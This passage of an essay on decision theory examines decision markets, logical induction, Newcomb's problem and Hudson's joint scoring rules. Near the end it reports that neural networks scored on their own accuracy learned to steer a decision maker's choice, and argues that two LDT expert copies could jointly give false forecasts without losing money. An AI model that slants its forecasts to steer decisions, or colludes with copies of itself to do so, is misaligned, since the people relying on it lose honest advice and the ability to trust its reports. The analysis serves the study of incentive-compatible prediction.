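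Following the price can also expose an LDT agent to blackmail. In another example from *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a firm asks one of these organisations for a $500,000 grant in return for services worth $100,000. The tokens would normally be worth $0.99 if the firm received the grant and $1.00 if it didn't. The firm threatens to withdraw its services if the organisation refuses, so the tokens would be worth only $0.965 after a refusal. The proposal now passes because $0.99 is more than 2% above $0.965.

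The prices are accurate once the firm has made the threat, but a policy of paying attracts threats. Paying costs about 1 cent per token, and being punished for refusing costs 3.5 cents. An LDT agent who chooses her policy in advance therefore refuses if refusing would make such threats less than about 29% as common as paying would. An organisation that must always follow the higher price can't adopt this policy. LDT doesn't recommend the payment, so the agent avoids this loss by using prices as evidence and keeping the right to act against them.

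### Bets that never settle

When an organisation follows market prices to choose its actions, the errors most likely to last are those that make good options look bad. If traders overvalue an action, the organisation takes it, their bets settle, and they lose money. If they undervalue a good action, the organisation doesn't take it, and the exchange refunds their bets, so they lose nothing for being wrong.

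Someone who notices such an error may not find it worth correcting. Suppose a share costs $0.50 and is worth $0.80 if the organisation takes the action, but there is only a 2% chance that it will. A buyer expects to earn 0.02 × $0.30 = 0.6 cents. If the exchange holds her money for a year, she gives up the 2 cents it would have earned in a savings account paying 4%. She will buy only if the chance of the action is above about 7%.

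The same problem affects agents that use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the method in 2016. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market where the traders are simple computer programs. As proofs arrive, programs that bet badly lose money and influence. The method guarantees that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

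An agent can treat its own future action as one of these statements and choose whichever action has the highest expected payoff at the current prices. But if it never takes an action, bets conditional on that action never settle, so the market's guarantee does little to correct their prices.

Suppose such an agent faces Newcomb's problem every day and always takes both boxes. One internal trader values taking one box at $100,000, reasoning that the opaque box is probably empty and that the choice can't change this. Another values it at $900,000, reasoning that the predictor would foresee the choice. If the price stays near $100,000, the agent never takes one box, so neither trader loses money to the other.

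The agent might try one-boxing occasionally to find out. If the predictor can foresee when it will do this, the box is usually full, and the trader who said $100,000 loses. If the agent uses a random device that the predictor can't foresee, the predictor expects two-boxing, the box is usually empty, and the trader who said $900,000 loses. So how the agent experiments can determine which theory its beliefs come to support. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent who repeats whatever has worked best follows EDT. This result requires the agent to have a record of trying each action under the conditions it now faces.

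An updateless agent should sometimes base its choice on market prices from before certain bets settled, as the updateless trader did when she refused Finnveden's bet after finding a proof. But earlier prices come from traders who had learned less, so the agent would need a rule for how far back to go.

### Deciding at random

An organisation can get causal estimates by sometimes choosing at random and settling bets only in those cases. A random choice doesn't depend on the chair's motives or on what traders have discovered. In Dynomight's market, coin A would then trade at $0.60 and coin B at $0.59.

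In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less demanding version, in which the organisation randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. A commenter asks whether bets should then settle only on the random rejections, and the arithmetic suggests they should. If the organisation would accept half of all proposals, it rejects 2.5% of proposals at random and 50% deliberately. Fewer than one rejection in twenty is then random, so if bets settle on all rejections, the price still mostly reflects the deliberate ones.

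The market can only price bad options if the random choice includes them. A 1% chance of taking an action that would lose $50 million costs $500,000 on average. Rare settlement also makes it cheaper to manipulate prices. If the organisation settles bets in 1% of cases and approves half of those proposals, the consultant who lost $400,000 by keeping the price high would lose an average of $2,000. In the other 99% of cases, the organisation would still follow the price he had set. Honest traders who bet against him would also have most of their bets refunded.

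Random settlement can also remove the link between a decision and a prediction of it, which an LDT decision maker wants to keep. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor forecasts what a firm does when it isn't randomising. If the firm normally takes one box, the price for taking one box is $900,000 and the price for taking both is $901,000. If it normally takes both, the prices are $100,000 and $101,000. Taking both is priced $1,000 higher in either case, so the firm takes both, as CDT would, and averages about $101,000 instead of $900,000.

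That is only a missed gain, but the same method, which protects the firm from the chair's hidden motives, loses money to a seller who can predict the firm's choices. In the Adversarial Offer, the seller predicts with 75% accuracy and puts $3 in each box she expects the firm not to buy. If bets on the boxes' contents settle only when a random device picks the box, the contents of at least one box must trade at $1.50 or more, for the same reason that a CDT buyer values one that highly. The firm buys that box for $1 and loses $0.25 on average. With ordinary conditional bets, accurate traders would value the contents of either box at $0.75, so the firm would decline.

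The firm could avoid this by choosing its decision rule at random before the predictor studies it, then settling bets according to which rule it drew. The predictor would respond to the rule, so the prices in Newcomb's problem would again be about $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. These prices approximate what an LDT agent wants to know, but the method doesn't help with predictions made before the draw.

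### Making predictors compete

A decision maker can also ask experts for probabilities and pay them for accuracy. A single expert may then steer her towards whichever action is easiest to predict. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the decision maker wants a good outcome. Action 1 gives a 50% chance of it and action 2 gives 25%. The expert's score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. If he is honest, she takes action 1 and his expected score is ln(0.5) = −0.69. If he says that action 1 has only a 20% chance, she takes action 2, and his honest forecast for that action scores

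0.25 × ln(0.25) + 0.75 × ln(0.75) = −0.56.

An expert who advises a decision maker can get a better score by lying. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is a single expert and the decision maker always takes the action he rates best.

Hudson's solution uses at least two experts and pays each one his own score minus the average score of the others. An action whose outcome is easier to predict raises everyone's score equally, so no expert gains by steering the decision maker towards it. She judges each action by the most favourable forecast that any expert gave. If one expert lies and says 20% for action 1 while the other honestly says 50%, she still takes action 1, and the liar expects to lose 0.22 to his rival. If an expert exaggerates how good a bad action is and she takes it, a rival who forecast it honestly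 expects to outscore him. Hudson proves that she takes the best action in every equilibrium, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum payments of this kind can achieve this.

The proof assumes all the experts know the true probabilities. Zero-sum scoring gives them a strict incentive to be honest only about the action the trader takes, though large errors about other actions can still cost them money. She can extend the strict incentive to other actions by sometimes choosing at random, and she can leave out any action she is unwilling to take. In small simulations with eight actions, Hudson found that neural networks trained with zero-sum scores became more accurate and led to better decisions, while networks trained on their own accuracy learned to influence the choice.

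Hudson's proof assumes that the rivals' forecasts stay fixed when an expert changes its own. Two LDT experts who know that they are copies would not assume this. If each expects both to give the same forecast, their payments are zero whatever they say, so they have no reason to be honest. If they prefer action 2 for some other reason, both can say 20% for action 1 without losing money. In one of Hudson's simulations, the network competed against a copy of itself, but the training method treated the copy's forecast as a constant. A decision maker who hires LDT experts would need at least one whose reasoning doesn't match the others'.
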